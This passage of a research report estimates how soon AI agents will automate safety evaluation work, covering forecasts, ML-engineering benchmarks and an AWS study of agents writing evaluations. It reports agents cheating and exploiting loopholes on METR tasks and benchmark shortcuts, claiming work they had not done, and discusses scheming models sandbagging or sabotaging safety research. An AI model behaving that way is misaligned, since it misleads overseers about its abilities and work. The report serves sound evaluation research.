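His other examples follow a similar pattern. In red-teaming, where people try to make a model misbehave, thousands of agents could run attack procedures that people designed, and agents could later invent new ones. In monitoring, where one model watches another for harmful actions, he expects even research automation to be useful early, because there are many small things to vary, such as the monitor's prompt or its fine-tuning data. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, agents could label the model's internal features once researchers have settled the conceptual question. Hobbhahn expects entirely new approaches to interpretability to be significantly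 harder to automate than the median capabilities project. The feedback problem is one obstacle here too, since researchers have struggled for about five years to agree on how to evaluate a new approach.

Africa also expects the well-specified parts to be automated first. He predicts that agents will do nearly all well-specified technical work relevant to alignment within 6 to 12 months, and one of his examples is running a suite of benchmarks on a new model.

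For his third step, Hobbhahn imagines about a million highly complex scenarios, and the main difficulty is checking their quality. Spending five minutes on each would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work, so people would have to check a sample or rely on other models. A mistake in the shared specification could also affect every scenario.

Hobbhahn himself raises the related problem that an agent may be less capable than the model it is writing tests for. He thinks this is fine when testing tendencies but makes testing capability harder. He hopes agents can build capability tests that a program can score even if no current system can pass them. Such tests would show whether a model had completed a task, but someone would still have to decide whether the task was a good test of the danger.

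### Wehner's seven-factor model

Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) tries to quantify these differences. It estimates the order in which AI will speed up ten areas of AI research tenfold, so that a field makes ten years of progress, at today's pace, in one. A field could reach that speedup without full automation, for example if agents did its most labour-intensive tasks.

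Five of the areas are safety research: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI work they can't easily check), AI control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) and dangerous-capability evaluations. The other five are capabilities research: pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding, and training and inference efficiency. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means the area is easier to speed up, and took a weighted average.

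To score the areas, Wehner skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about the daily work in each one. Wehner estimated available data by counting papers on Google Scholar, and the balance between insight and engineering by having a small Claude model rate ten papers per area. Wehner also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to score every area on every factor. The final scores weight Wehner's judgements and the chatbots' five to three.

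Dangerous-capability evaluations scored 5.93, the highest of the five safety areas, and agent scaffolding scored 7.35, the highest of all ten areas. Scaffolding is a useful comparison because evaluators build scaffolds themselves. The last column of the table below shows how much each factor contributes to the 1.42-point gap. Each contribution is the difference between the two areas' scores on that factor, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by the total weight of 8.6.

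| Factor | Weight | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Agent scaffolding | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.62 | 7.50 | +1.13 |
| Risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 9.00 | +0.37 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 5.38 | 8.75 | +0.20 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.12 | 5.88 | +0.04 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 7.56 | 7.50 | −0.01 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 7.50 | −0.01 |
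| Limited by labour rather than computation | 2.5 | 7.62 | 6.62 | −0.29 |
| Weighted average | | 5.93 | 7.35 | 1.42 |

(The contributions add up to 1.43 because of rounding.)

The two areas score almost the same on engineering content, at 7.56 and 7.50, which fits the evidence from job postings that they need similar skills. Feedback quality accounts for about 1.13 points, or roughly 80% of the net gap. If evaluations had feedback as good as scaffolding's, they would score about 7.06, almost the same as training efficiency. Without the feedback factor, the gap shrinks to 0.41 points and evaluations move from fifth of the ten areas to second, behind scaffolding.

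Scheming, where an AI secretly works against its developers, contributes the next most to the gap. Wehner reasons that a misaligned AI might underperform at research or sabotage it, and that safety research is more at risk. Without scheming, the gap would still be about 1.10 points, so most of it doesn't depend on AI systems being hostile.

The result also depends heavily on which area of machine learning research evaluations are compared with. Post-training methods scored 6.21, only slightly above evaluations, and pre-training algorithms scored 5.37, below them, because a shortage of computation limits how much extra labour can help. The model therefore predicts that evaluation work will lag behind the parts of machine learning research with quick feedback and modest computing needs, where an engineer's labour matters most, rather than behind the whole field.

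Wehner spent about a week on the model and is quite uncertain about the individual scores and the weights, and the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The model leaves out how easily researchers can split work into parallel tasks, where people hold up the process, what partial automation does and whether researchers move between areas. It also forecasts only an order, so a gap of 1.42 points can't be converted into months. The decomposition is therefore most useful as a clear statement of what Wehner and the chatbots believed, which was that evaluation is about as engineering-heavy as scaffolding and much harder to judge.

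### Why another ranking puts evaluations lower

The LessWrong post *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* ranks evaluations sixth of ten safety fields, behind scalable oversight, interpretability, AI control and two fields that study deliberately or accidentally misaligned models. It gives evaluations 2 out of 5 for feedback quality and 4 out of 5 for economic incentive. The incentive is fairly strong because models are outgrowing existing tests and developers want to create their own tests and safety thresholds.

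Wehner's model, by contrast, puts dangerous-capability evaluations ahead of every other safety area. The two authors disagree about the ranking mainly because they are answering different questions. They roughly agree about feedback, since 2 out of 5 is close to Wehner's 3.62 out of 10.

The LessWrong author asks how soon AI will run a field's entire research process with few or no people involved, and assumes an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning. Given such an AI, a field that is mostly code has no advantage, and how soon it is automated depends on its hardest remaining step. For evaluations, the author thinks this step is design, because models aren't very good at coming up with new ideas. Wehner asks only about a tenfold speedup, so a field can do well on that measure if agents can take over a lot of its engineering, even if people still have to design the tests.

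The LessWrong ranking also uses only two factors. If we keep only feedback and economic incentive in Wehner's model, with their original weights, AI control replaces evaluations in first place among the safety areas, with a score of 4.42. Evaluations score 3.91, almost the same as scalable oversight at 3.90 and interpretability at 3.88. Evaluations led in the full model mainly because of their engineering content, and partly because their tasks are short.

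Finally, the LessWrong author's category is broader because it includes tests of what models tend to do, which the author thinks are harder to validate than tests of what they can do. Neither ranking is strong evidence about dates or even the exact order. The LessWrong author calls the post rough and hand-wavy, and evaluations have the same total score as the fields in fourth and fifth place. But together, the two rankings suggest that evaluation could be among the first safety fields to get a large speedup, yet far from the first in which people become unnecessary.

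### Replies from those who expect joint automation

Someone who expects evaluation and machine learning engineering to be automated together could reply that capability tests have firmer ground truth than the argument about feedback implies. If a model breaks into a test server, it is capable of doing so, however people define hacking. The LessWrong author thinks smaller models can help establish the right answers for capability tests. Carlsmith worries about judging conceptual alignment research, but he is generally less worried about judging AI's work in many other safety applications, among which he lists risk evaluation.

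This reply works for tests that a model passes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it. Developers who argue that a model is safe usually need to rely on failures, which are the results with the weakest ground truth.

Another reply is that much machine learning research is hard to judge too. Carlsmith thinks parts of capabilities research resemble normal science, since researchers have to interpret data, come up with hypotheses and choose between experiments. One reader of Wehner's post noted that the capabilities areas it covers all belong to the current approach to language models and leave out the kind of work that produced the transformer, the architecture those models use. Wehner agreed that the forecast would matter much less if more general AI came from a different approach.

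Feedback in capabilities research may also get slower as models improve. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, argued in reply to Wehner that once an AI does well at most week-long tasks, getting a useful signal from running it on difficult tasks takes a long time. Researchers would have to work hard to speed up the test or find a faster proxy. He thinks safety research is less affected because many of its proxies take less time. But dangerous-capability evaluators would probably still have the problem, since they also have to measure what models can do on long tasks.

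These points reduce the difference between evaluation and machine learning *research* more than the difference between evaluation and machine learning *engineering*, because an engineer who wants a training script to use less computation can still measure whether it does.

Feedback quality can also improve. Wehner recommends building more model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. An evaluator could then measure how often a test finds the flaw, and an agent could work on raising that number. The LessWrong author gives this field 4 out of 5 for feedback for the same reason. Model organisms would turn part of the validity problem into the task of raising a score, but a test that finds planted flaws may still miss ones that arise naturally in training.

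Wehner also concedes that a general advance in AI could speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, much as the argument from a general research skill predicts. The order would then matter less, even if feedback in evaluation is poor today.

### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

If a benchmark of machine learning engineering gives an agent a fixed metric and rewards it for improving the result, a high score is good evidence of the engineering skill that evaluation and research engineering share. It provides little evidence of whether the agent could have chosen the metric. Benchmarks that also test this choice would be better evidence of whether an agent can do the whole job of evaluation engineering.

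The most direct test is whether agents can build valid evaluations. If poor feedback delays automation, agents should produce working code well before experts find the resulting tests informative. Hobbhahn's view implies that agents should do much better when people supply the threat model and the specification. If agents did equally well without them, the case for joint automation would be much stronger.

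Some alignment problems have a metric to improve, and agents may do well on those while still being poor at interpreting an unexpected result or defining a new problem. How far an experiment's results extend to alignment research depends on which of Carlsmith's three kinds of work the agents were given, and how much of the field consists of that kind.

A long delay in automating the conceptual steps matters only if those steps take a lot of expert time. If agents write all the code and an expert can check the threat model and the conclusions in an afternoon, the delay would make little practical difference. If each evaluation still needs weeks of expert attention, the number of experts will limit how many good evaluations can be made, however quickly agents write the code.

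## What benchmarks of machine learning engineering show

Since 2024, researchers have built several benchmarks that give an agent a machine learning problem, a computer and a time limit, and grade what it produces. They are the most direct measure so far of the coding and experimentation that evaluation engineers and research engineers share. Agents now do well on the easier competitions in the best-known benchmark. But most of the benchmarks supply the metric, which an evaluation engineer has to choose or build.

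### MLE-bench and its medals

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench*, a set of tasks for agents, from 75 past Kaggle competitions, after screening 586 by hand for relevance to modern machine learning engineering. Each task has a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. The agent has 24 hours and one GPU to train models and submit a file of predictions for data whose correct answers it hasn't seen. It can use a local server to check whether the file is valid but not how well it scores, so it has to set aside some of the training data to measure its progress.

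The grading code then awards medals by Kaggle's rules, as if the agent had entered the original competition. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, for example, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. The comparison with human competitors is only approximate, because Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets for many competitions and agents can use techniques that the original competitors didn't have.

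The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, earned medals in 16.9% of attempts. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 0.8% with a general-purpose scaffold called MLAB. An evaluator who had tried only MLAB would have underestimated the model about tenfold. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs the researchers read, the agent never tried to use it.

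More attempts also helped. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a competition and c of them earn medals. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one medal is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Averaged over all competitions, this rose from 16.9% for one attempt to 34.1% for eight. However, pass@k assumes that someone can tell which of the eight attempts succeeded. On a Kaggle task the hidden grader can do this, but for a new evaluation nobody has such a grader until an evaluation engineer writes one.

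By October 2026, leading models were earning medals in about three quarters of the easier competitions. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues thought an experienced engineer could solve sensibly in under two hours, not counting training time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% in the paper's own harness and 72.7% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 72.7% in the paper's harness and 77.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each of these gaps is one competition, which is worth about 4.5 points. The best scores still leave some room for improvement, but the Lite version hardly distinguishes the leading models.

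These numbers can't be compared directly with the original 16.9%, because Lite leaves out the 53 harder competitions, and Du and colleagues used a more powerful GPU and half the time. Other high scores need similar care. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 85.71% of competitions, which is six of the seven its developers selected from Lite, each run once. *The FM Agent* (2025) covers all 75 competitions and claims top performance in 33.

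Du and colleagues also showed how much developers can raise such scores by training for them. They converted other Kaggle competitions into training tasks and rewarded a fairly small model for each experiment: −1 if its code crashed, about 1 for a bronze or silver medal and about 2 for a gold, with a small adjustment for improving on its previous attempt. This, together with training on examples of good work, raised the model's score on Lite from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with much larger models. The model probably learned something more general than how to win particular competitions, because the training tasks excluded any that overlapped with the benchmark and the model also got better at optimising agent scaffolds. However, developers can only train this way on work that already has a score.

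### RE-Bench and the effect of time

The seven environments of RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, are closer to the work of an AI company than Kaggle competitions are. Each is an open-ended research-engineering problem that should take an expert about eight hours, and agents are compared with 61 human experts. In one environment, the agent has to build a scaffold for a language model, which evaluation engineers do regularly. This environment provides the most direct evidence about evaluation work in any of these benchmarks, but it is a single task.

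On RE-Bench, agents did better than the experts when both had little time, and worse when both had a lot. Agents write code much faster than people, but people were better at using extra hours to improve on a first solution. PaperBench points out that most RE-Bench tasks give the agent a scoring function that measures its performance perfectly, so it can try something, look at the score and try again. Agents would lack this advantage when building an evaluation.

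METR has since included the seven tasks in the set it uses to estimate time horizons. They were among the longest in the original set, but by METR's strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol already has a time horizon of more than eight hours.

### PaperBench and its rubrics

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a machine learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its experiments. The agent has no finished scorer and can't see the original researchers' code or the grading rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what counts as success. The benchmark uses 20 papers, all from a leading machine learning conference in 2024.

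When the agent finishes, its code runs again on a fresh machine, so that results it merely typed in don't count as reproduced. An LLM judge then grades the submission against a rubric structured as a tree. The top level might require that the paper's main contributions hold up, while the lowest level lists small pass-or-fail requirements, such as having trained a certain model with certain settings. Some requirements concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top is the agent's result. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total.

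The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with or studying for machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. As in RE-Bench, the model was ahead early on, but people gained more from extra time. o1's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

A change of scaffold reversed the order of the two leading models at replicating research. When Starace and colleagues prevented agents from finishing early and told them to work in small steps, o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% while Claude fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

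It is unclear how the models of 2026 would do on the full PaperBench test. A single run of o1 on every paper cost about $8,000, and grading added about $1,300. In a cheaper version, Code-Dev, the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports results on a small part of Code-Dev, with agents limited to one hour. For o1, scores on Code-Dev correlated only weakly with scores on the full benchmark (r = 0.48), so Code-Dev results are weak evidence of whether an agent could carry a replication through to working results. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies the PaperBench format to reproducing science across disciplines.

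### Tests that require research as well as engineering

Several newer benchmarks also test whether agents can devise their own methods. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier benchmarks for concentrating on engineering, and chose eight fundamental problems, such as protecting a model against poisoned training data. The agent starts from working code for a well-known method and has to improve on it. Agents that tried a wider variety of approaches did better. But the agent can't choose the measure of success, because Zou and colleagues supply the evaluation code and protect it from changes.

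AIRS-Bench consists of 20 problems from published papers, each with a dataset, a metric and the best published result, but no starting code. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used it to test ways of choosing which experiment an agent should run next. The scoring converts each raw score s to −log10|s − p|, where p is a perfect score, then rescales the result so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best published result gets 1. The logarithm makes an improvement of a given size count for more near a perfect score.

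For example, suppose the worst agent gets 50% of answers wrong, the published best gets 5% wrong and a new agent gets 10% wrong. The negative base-10 logarithms of these error rates are about 0.3, 1.3 and 1.0, so the new agent scores (1.0 − 0.3) / (1.3 − 0.3) = 0.7, even though it makes twice as many errors as the published best.

Foster and colleagues' agent averaged 0.684 without help in choosing experiments and 0.729 with their best method, and it set new records on two tasks. Always choosing the candidate solution that scored best on the hidden test would have raised the average to 0.759. In this setup, better choices among the agent's own ideas could therefore close less than a third of the gap to the published results. Closing the rest would require better ideas, better implementation or a different way of searching. The agent used a fairly small open model, so a leading model might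 score higher.

Results were much worse in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026). *ResearchGym* took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving everything else, including the evaluation scripts. An agent using GPT-5 had to invent a method that beat the older ones, and it succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. In a single run it beat the method from one of the original papers, so it was capable of very good work but rarely produced it. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a similar gap between their best and their usual performance.

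The most demanding of these tests gives the agent no single metric on about half its problems. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists also set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless. The agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, run it and write a paper.

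Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, even though the instructions stated the conditions in full. Most papers (114) failed an integrity check, usually because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The newest models did better on this check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of 15 papers, against 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also the judge, and it might have favoured its own work.

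| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it has to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite | Data and a metric | A trained model | Leading models earn medals in about 73–77% of competitions |
| AIRS-Bench | A problem, data and a metric | A method and all the code | 0.684 to 0.729, where 1 is the best published result |
| ResearchGym | Code for older methods and a grader | A better method | GPT-5 beats the older methods in 1 of 15 runs |
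| *Into the Unknown* | A paper, its code, a research direction and conditions | Experiments and a paper | None of 135 papers meets every condition |

Agents do worse on benchmarks that leave more for them to decide, as the argument about feedback quality would lead us to expect. But the benchmarks also differ in which models they test and how strictly they grade. ResearchGym's main results come from GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and a paper in *Into the Unknown* fails if it misses a single condition. The table is therefore evidence that research is harder than engineering for agents, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is, and it doesn't show how fast the gap is closing.

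### METR's time horizon

The benchmarks above each have their own scale, so they can't easily show how fast agents are improving overall. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks: 66 that take a person a few seconds, 97 in areas such as software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the seven from RE-Bench. They timed people on most of them and had each model attempt them too. For each model, they then fitted a curve of the form

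P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a β of about 0.86. On such a curve, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than five minutes. The curve may well be wrong this far from the data, but it illustrates why a model with a long time horizon can still make frequent mistakes on short tasks. Those mistakes matter for evaluation work if nobody will check the result.

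Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, though METR later lowered some of the values for recent models by up to 20%.

These rates are relevant to evaluation engineering only if they also hold for less tidy work. Kwa and colleagues checked this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is some of the best evidence that the automation of evaluation engineering will follow that of machine learning engineering with a steady lag. However, even the messy tasks had automatic scorers, so the check doesn't cover work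 whose success is hard to judge.

The tasks also need much less background knowledge than typical work in the middle of a project. METR tested agents on problems from its own code, which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix as the code's maintainers did. The agents' results matched the time horizon trend when METR measured the length of the problems by the contractors' times. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced evaluation engineer much less than eight hours on a system she already knows.

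### One model with estimates from 11 to 270 hours

METR's test set has too few long tasks for 2026 models, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Cheating has made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored this way, Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. METR also tried excluding them, but this removed much of the data on several long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according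 to the trade publication R&D World. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the choice of how to score cheating changes the estimate by the equivalent of about 18 months of AI progress. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't have resolved this difference. METR needed long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and someone had to decide how to judge the model's ability when it cheated successfully. An agent that finds a loophole after hours of work may be very capable, but it hasn't shown that it can do the task. Better engineering could close some loopholes, but someone would still have to decide how to score runs that exploited the rest.

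### Passing the tests and doing the job

An automatic score can make an agent's work look more useful than it is, even when the agent doesn't cheat. In August 2025, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did the work had written tests for it, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed all the tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was good enough for a maintainer to accept without changes.

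Four of the 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took on average across the tasks. The agent still saved some time, but much less than passing the tests would suggest.

In all four submissions, the agent hadn't written adequate tests for its own code. Writing tests is probably the part of ordinary software engineering most similar to writing a scorer, because the programmer has to think of the ways the code could be wrong and check for them. So the agent could write code that passed other people's tests, but it couldn't yet write good tests itself. Four submissions from an early-2025 model are very weak evidence about agents today, but most benchmarks of machine learning engineering can't distinguish between these two skills.

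METR (2026) published a larger comparison the following March. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder. Agents released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025 wrote the contributions while attempting tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

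The two studies used different projects, agents and reviewers, so their results don't necessarily show that agents have improved from none acceptable to half. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human programmers, couldn't respond to feedback. Given a reviewer's comments, they might have fixed many of the problems, but someone would have had to write those comments. Automatic tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI has noted that some are so strict that they reject correct solutions.

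Agents get some high scores by using shortcuts that the benchmark's designers didn't intend. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 records of agents' runs on 15 benchmarks. They called a score misleading only if they had evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. For example, one task was to discover an efficient way of sorting numbers, and the agent got full marks for submitting a well-known published solution.

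Shao and colleagues measured the effect of a shortcut by subtracting an agent's score without it from the agent's score with it. The difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 where they could make this comparison. In AutoLab, one of the benchmarks they examined, they found exposed shortcuts and evidence that agents had used them in about two thirds of the tasks. Anyone using a benchmark to predict how soon agents can do evaluation work therefore has to read the transcripts first, which is itself evaluation work.

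### Which steps of evaluation work the benchmarks cover

The invented evaluation described earlier has ten steps, from stating a threat to reporting the results. Together, the benchmarks test some of these steps well and others hardly at all.

| Step of an evaluation | What the benchmarks test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat and the claim | Nothing; people choose the question or direction | None |
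| Design tasks | Designing experiments, in *Into the Unknown* | Weak |
| Build the isolated environment | Code that runs on a fresh machine, in PaperBench | Moderate |
| Write the scorer | Measuring one's own progress, in MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench | Weak |
| Time human baselines | Nothing; the benchmark's builders recruit people | None |
| Build the scaffold | One RE-Bench environment | Direct, but narrow |
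| Elicit | Raising a score by repeated experiments, in most of them | Good for the search, none for when to stop |
| Run | Long series of experiments, in MLE-bench and PaperBench | Good |
| Read transcripts | Finding faults in one's own experiments | Weak |
| Report | Papers that have to match the agent's records, in *Into the Unknown* | Moderate, and mostly discouraging |

The ratings are a judgement, and the one for scorers may be a little harsh. In MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench, the agent can't see its score on the hidden test, so it has to estimate the score itself and recognise when the estimate is too good, which is a question of validity. For example, if information about the answers has leaked into its training data, a high score on the data it set aside means little. But the agent knows which metric to estimate, and the hidden test will show whether its estimate was right, whereas an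 evaluation engineer measuring a new danger has neither advantage.

The scores support a fairly confident prediction that if a person supplies the tasks, the metric and a description of the environment, a leading agent in late 2026 can write most of the code, launch the runs and improve a scaffold until the score stops rising. The work would still need checking, because code that passes tests is often unusable and agents often claim work they haven't done. As scores on this kind of task rise, people will probably have to write less evaluation code.

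The scores are much less useful for predicting when agents will be able to design a valid evaluation, because the lag formula depends on the ratio of the time horizon required for evaluation work to that required for machine learning engineering. No benchmark here measures that ratio.

Building these benchmarks was itself evaluation engineering, so their construction gives a better idea of how hard evaluation design is. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality. Garikaparthi and colleagues used GPT-5 to help reduce 1,387 papers to 90 candidates, but chose the final five by hand, and they name reliable grading as the main obstacle to adding more. For *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics from the scientists'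 answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits, or between seven and eight per problem.

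## How well AI agents build evaluations

Most benchmarks of machine learning engineering give the agent metrics and scorers. Since 2025, several groups have had agents write these themselves, usually from a description of what to test. The agents often produce evaluation code that runs, but they are less reliable at making it measure the right thing. They do much better when people give them detailed instructions.

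### The AWS study

In one of the most detailed tests, *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had AI systems write evaluations of 20 existing agents. These included a trip planner, a hotel search agent and an agent that operates network switches, and they ranged from about 200 to 5,800 lines of code. Each came with five test scenarios and a set of traces, which are logs of the agent's runs.

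The researchers made two requests for each agent. The generic request was to create evaluation code from the agent's code and traces. The specific request also named something to measure, such as whether a medical agent had extracted the correct terms from a document. This gave 40 evaluations for each method and model.

One of the five methods was the researchers' own system, EvalAgent, which runs on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. At each stage, it loads what Zhou and colleagues call evaluation skills, which consist of written instructions on how to design an evaluation, reusable code and templates, and a tool that looks up current documentation for software libraries. The four baselines had no such skills.

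The main measure is Eval@1, the share of evaluations that run without errors and give a meaningful result on the first attempt. An evaluation fails if it gives every trace the same score or runs on made-up data. It also fails if it treats the agent's own answers as the correct ones, because the agent would then get the same score whatever it did.

| Method | What it had | Eval@1, Haiku 4.5 | Eval@1, Sonnet 4.5 |
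|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Code and traces, no tools | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Source code only | Code and tools, no traces | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Direct coding | Code, traces and tools | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Planning, then coding | The same, with a planning stage | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | The same, with a planning stage and skills | 62.5% | 65.0% |

The last two rows are the closest comparison because both methods involve planning before coding. With Sonnet 4.5, the skills raised the number of successful evaluations from 12 to 26 out of 40, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

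The source-code-only baseline was just two evaluations behind EvalAgent with Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues consider its score inflated because some of its evaluations ran on stubs, dummy code that stands in for the real agent. Under their own rule about made-up data, these evaluations should arguably have counted as failures, but they don't give a corrected score. This baseline also had an easier job because it didn't have to write code to read the traces.

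Telling the systems what to measure helped some of them. Averaged over the two models, the specific request raised the single-prompt baseline from 7.5% to 25% and direct coding from 20% to 32.5%, but it made almost no difference to the other planning baseline or to EvalAgent. This only modestly supports Hobbhahn's view that agents do much better with a human specification, although the specific requests were short and a full specification might have helped more.

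### Which faults are likely to last

Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet had the same cause. The code used DeepEval, a library for testing language models, which by default runs metrics asynchronously, so that one can start before another has finished. DeepEval needed both an ordinary and an asynchronous version of a function, and Sonnet wrote only the ordinary version. The code worked once someone turned asynchronous running off. Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing this problem would raise Eval@1 from 65% to 87.5%.

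The documentation tool mattered even more. Without it, EvalAgent's score with Sonnet fell from 65% to 20%, because the code named models in a format that the libraries didn't accept. That is lower than the planning baseline, which scored 30% with no skills. Much of EvalAgent's advantage therefore depends on up-to-date technical information, so we can't attribute the whole rise from 30% to 65% to better advice about evaluation.

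Faults like these may not last long. They usually produce an error message, and a developer who finds the cause can add one line to the instructions to prevent the same fault in every later evaluation. Retrying might also help, since eight of the 11 agents whose evaluations failed with Sonnet had failures under only one of the two requests. The smaller model, Haiku, failed about as often but for different reasons, such as misusing basic Python functions. Some of those errors didn't occur with Sonnet.

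Other faults concern what to measure. To evaluate the trip planner, the planning baseline wrote code that searched each itinerary for 30 action verbs. The code gave the sentence "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. Such an evaluation runs and can give different itineraries different scores, so it could pass Eval@1 even though it measures almost nothing about the quality of the trips.

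Zhou and colleagues examined the code that each method wrote with Sonnet for the 20 generic requests. They found keyword counting in 7 to 15 evaluations from each baseline and in 4 from EvalAgent, which usually gave an LLM judge a set of criteria instead.

The baselines also measured too many things. The planning baseline averaged 12 metrics and 1,902 lines of code per agent, compared with 1.4 metrics and 289 lines for EvalAgent, counting only metrics that the code defined as separate classes. Many of the extra metrics were easy to measure, such as response times, but had little to do with whether the agent had done its task. The extra metrics also made the code more fragile. When Zhou and colleagues asked for one metric, the planning and direct-coding baselines succeeded 50% and 55% of the time, close to EvalAgent's 60%. With five metrics, they fell to 40% and 30%, while EvalAgent reached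 65%.

Sometimes the code departed from the plan. For an agent that gives career advice, the planning baseline wrote a 1,031-line plan in which an expert would rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the code it then wrote checked for keywords instead. In this case the model could describe a sensible measure but replaced it with one that was easier to program. Someone who reviewed only the plan would have missed the substitution.

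The planning baseline also tended to write code that caught errors and kept running. When the code couldn't read the traces, it often reported zero for every metric instead of crashing. Eval@1 counts an evaluation that reports all zeros as a failure, but a single metric stuck at zero among 12 would be easier to miss.

These faults may not be permanent either, since EvalAgent reduced most of them with written guidance. But people who understood evaluation wrote that guidance. EvalAgent is therefore an example of Hobbhahn's pipeline automation, and it shows how much a good process can improve the evaluations a model builds without changing the model.

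Three experts also compared EvalAgent's evaluations with the planning baseline's without knowing which was which. They preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of comparisons and the baseline's in 10%, and the rest were ties. The preferred evaluations may still be invalid. Zhou and colleagues were also testing their own system with criteria they had chosen, and these favoured the concise code that EvalAgent was designed to write. They tested only Claude models, and Anthropic has since replaced the two that wrote the evaluations, so the percentages are probably out of date. The list of faults is still useful because we can check newer models for them.

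### Newer models and harder assignments

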